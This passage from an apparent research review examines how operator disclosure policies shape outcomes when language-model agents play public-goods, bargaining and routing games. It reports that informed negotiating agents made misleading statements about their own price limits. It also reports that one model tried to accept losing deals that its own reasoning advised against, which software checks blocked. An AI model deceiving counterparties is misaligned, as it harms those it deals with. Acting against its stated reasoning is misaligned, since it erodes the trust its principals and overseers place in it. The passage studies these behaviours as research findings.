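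In some repeated games, threats can also keep agents at outcomes worse than any one-round equilibrium, in which case the one-round price of anarchy does not cap the operator's gain. This cannot happen in the two games above, because an agent can guarantee itself at least its worst equilibrium payoff, whatever the others do, by keeping its tokens or staying at home. The measured cap is valid whether or not threats can have this effect.

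The study's largest limitation is that it used only one model. Ilami and Heydari present the pattern as a regularity in one population of agents, and they adjusted the games in pilot runs so that information could make a difference. Baseline behaviour varies widely between models. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports that, in a public-goods game without supervision or communication, Claude agents gave an average of 10 tokens out of 20, Grok agents gave 1.5, and Qwen agents gave none. If agents copy what they see, links between them could spread generosity in one population but have no effect in one where no agent gives. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents tend to cooperate in two competitive games when they have the opportunity, but that the result depends on the model and the prompt.

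### When only one side of a bargain knows more

An operator can also inform one agent about another but not the other way around. Standard bargaining models predict that the informed side will take most of the gain. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested five language models and found that the uninformed side did better with all of them. A buyer and a seller, both copies of the same model, named prices at the same time in up to six rounds and could send each other messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers got 52% of the gain when both sides knew each other's price limits, and 70% when only the seller knew both limits. When only the buyer knew both, the seller got 68%.

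The uninformed agents won by opening with extreme demands. In about two thirds of the trials, their opening offer was beyond what the other side could accept, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew the limits. The informed agents made misleading statements about their own limits, but they made milder opening offers and conceded more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare ignorance to a commitment to a tough position. They found no such effect in the smaller model they used for training experiments.

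The operator had little room to improve welfare, because the agents agreed in at least 97.5% of trials under every policy and every agreement created the whole gain. The measured cap was at most 1.01, meaning that welfare could rise by no more than 1% over full disclosure, so the choice of policy in effect only changed who got the money.

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a supplier that knew the purchaser's price limit captured up to 56% of the gain in one setting and 68% in another, the highest shares at any level of information. When the supplier knew only that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no alternative, the two almost never reached agreement in one of the settings. These results rest on three runs per condition.

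The order of moves may explain part of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues' supplier always spoke first. In Erdogan and colleagues' two-message negotiations, when the seller made the offer, giving exact numbers only to the seller raised its gain for all ten models, compared with coarse disclosure to both sides. When the buyer made the offer, the seller's gain stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten. A seller that can only accept or refuse an offer has little use for knowing how much the buyer could have paid.

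### Agents that stay out of equilibrium

The clearest evidence that language models can violate the assumptions behind the price of anarchy comes from a routing game. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose daily between two identical roads. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of agents on the road, so an even split takes 60 minutes. In the worst equilibrium, where every agent tosses a coin, the average is 60.8 minutes, which makes the price of anarchy only about 1.01.

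All agents knew these rules and their own recent travel times. The operator varied a message that went to everyone:

| Daily message | Average trip in minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 |
| The same, with a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 95 |

Without a message, almost all the agents switched roads every day and moved the congestion with them. With the warning, about 96% stayed on the crowded road because they expected others to leave it. When 47 agents were on that road and three on the other, a single agent that switched would have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26. Few did, and none of the ten groups changed this pattern in 100 rounds.

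If these agents had played any equilibrium, no message could have improved their average travel time by more than about 1%. But naming the less crowded road improved it by a factor of 1.5 compared with no message, and by 1.11 compared with publishing both travel times. The theorem is correct, but it assumes equilibrium, and these agents were not in one. The cap measured with both travel times published is 71/60, or about 1.18, and it holds.

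More information sometimes made trips longer here too. When Ezaki and colleagues added yesterday's travel times to the message that named the less crowded road, the average trip rose from 64 to 80 minutes. In groups of 20, they also gave the warning to some agents and the travel times to the rest. Trips averaged 71 minutes when no agents got the warning, 65 when five did and 95 when all 20 did. As in the three-road game, a private policy worked because it stopped the agents from all doing the same thing, although here the agents were not responding rationally to what they knew.

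How far agents stray from equilibrium depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With the warning, GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 92 minutes without reasoning and 70 to 75 when allowed to reason before answering. But agents using GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road with its default reasoning even without the warning, and averaged 92 minutes. All the prompts asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this behaviour.

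People did much better, with twelve groups of 20 participants averaging about 62 minutes whether they saw the travel times or the warning. Some participants regularly followed the message and others regularly did the reverse, whereas copies of one model mostly did the same thing. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents under the warning, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. An operator that looked only at the overall average of 71 minutes would miss that its own agents' long trips made the people's short trips possible.

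*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* proves that agents which merely predict the others' next actions and respond well to them will eventually come close to a one-round equilibrium. The theorem applies only to agents that learn from evidence of what the others do. Ezaki and colleagues' agents kept predicting that the other road would fill up, despite plenty of evidence that it was nearly empty, so an operator cannot take such learning for granted.

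### Beliefs, delays and losing deals

Disclosure policies for a single agent depend on how it revises its beliefs. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compared the beliefs that models stated after seeing evidence with those implied by Bayes's rule. Large models matched the rule moderately well and small ones less well, but all deviated from it, even when prompted to follow it. These deviations are another reason for the safety margin described earlier.

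In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conducted 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The buyer knew how strong demand was and the seller did not. The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases and achieved 95.4% of the first-best gain. If only the final contracts mattered, any other policy would have a gain factor of at most 1.05. But the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. If delay reduces the value of a deal, this lost a further 21–34% of the first-best gain, depending on how patient the two sides were. The cap of 1.05 is then too low, because a policy that speeds up agreement could gain much more.

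Some agents also accept deals that harm them. The weakest models that Liang and Xu tested agreed to contracts with a loss for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest in none. In tests by Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5, a recent model, tried to accept a losing price in eight of 90 negotiations under secrecy, in five under coarse disclosure and in none under full disclosure. In 11 of these 13 cases, the model had recommended refusing in its written reasoning. The software blocked all 13 deals, and an operator can add the same check whenever it knows the agent's limit.
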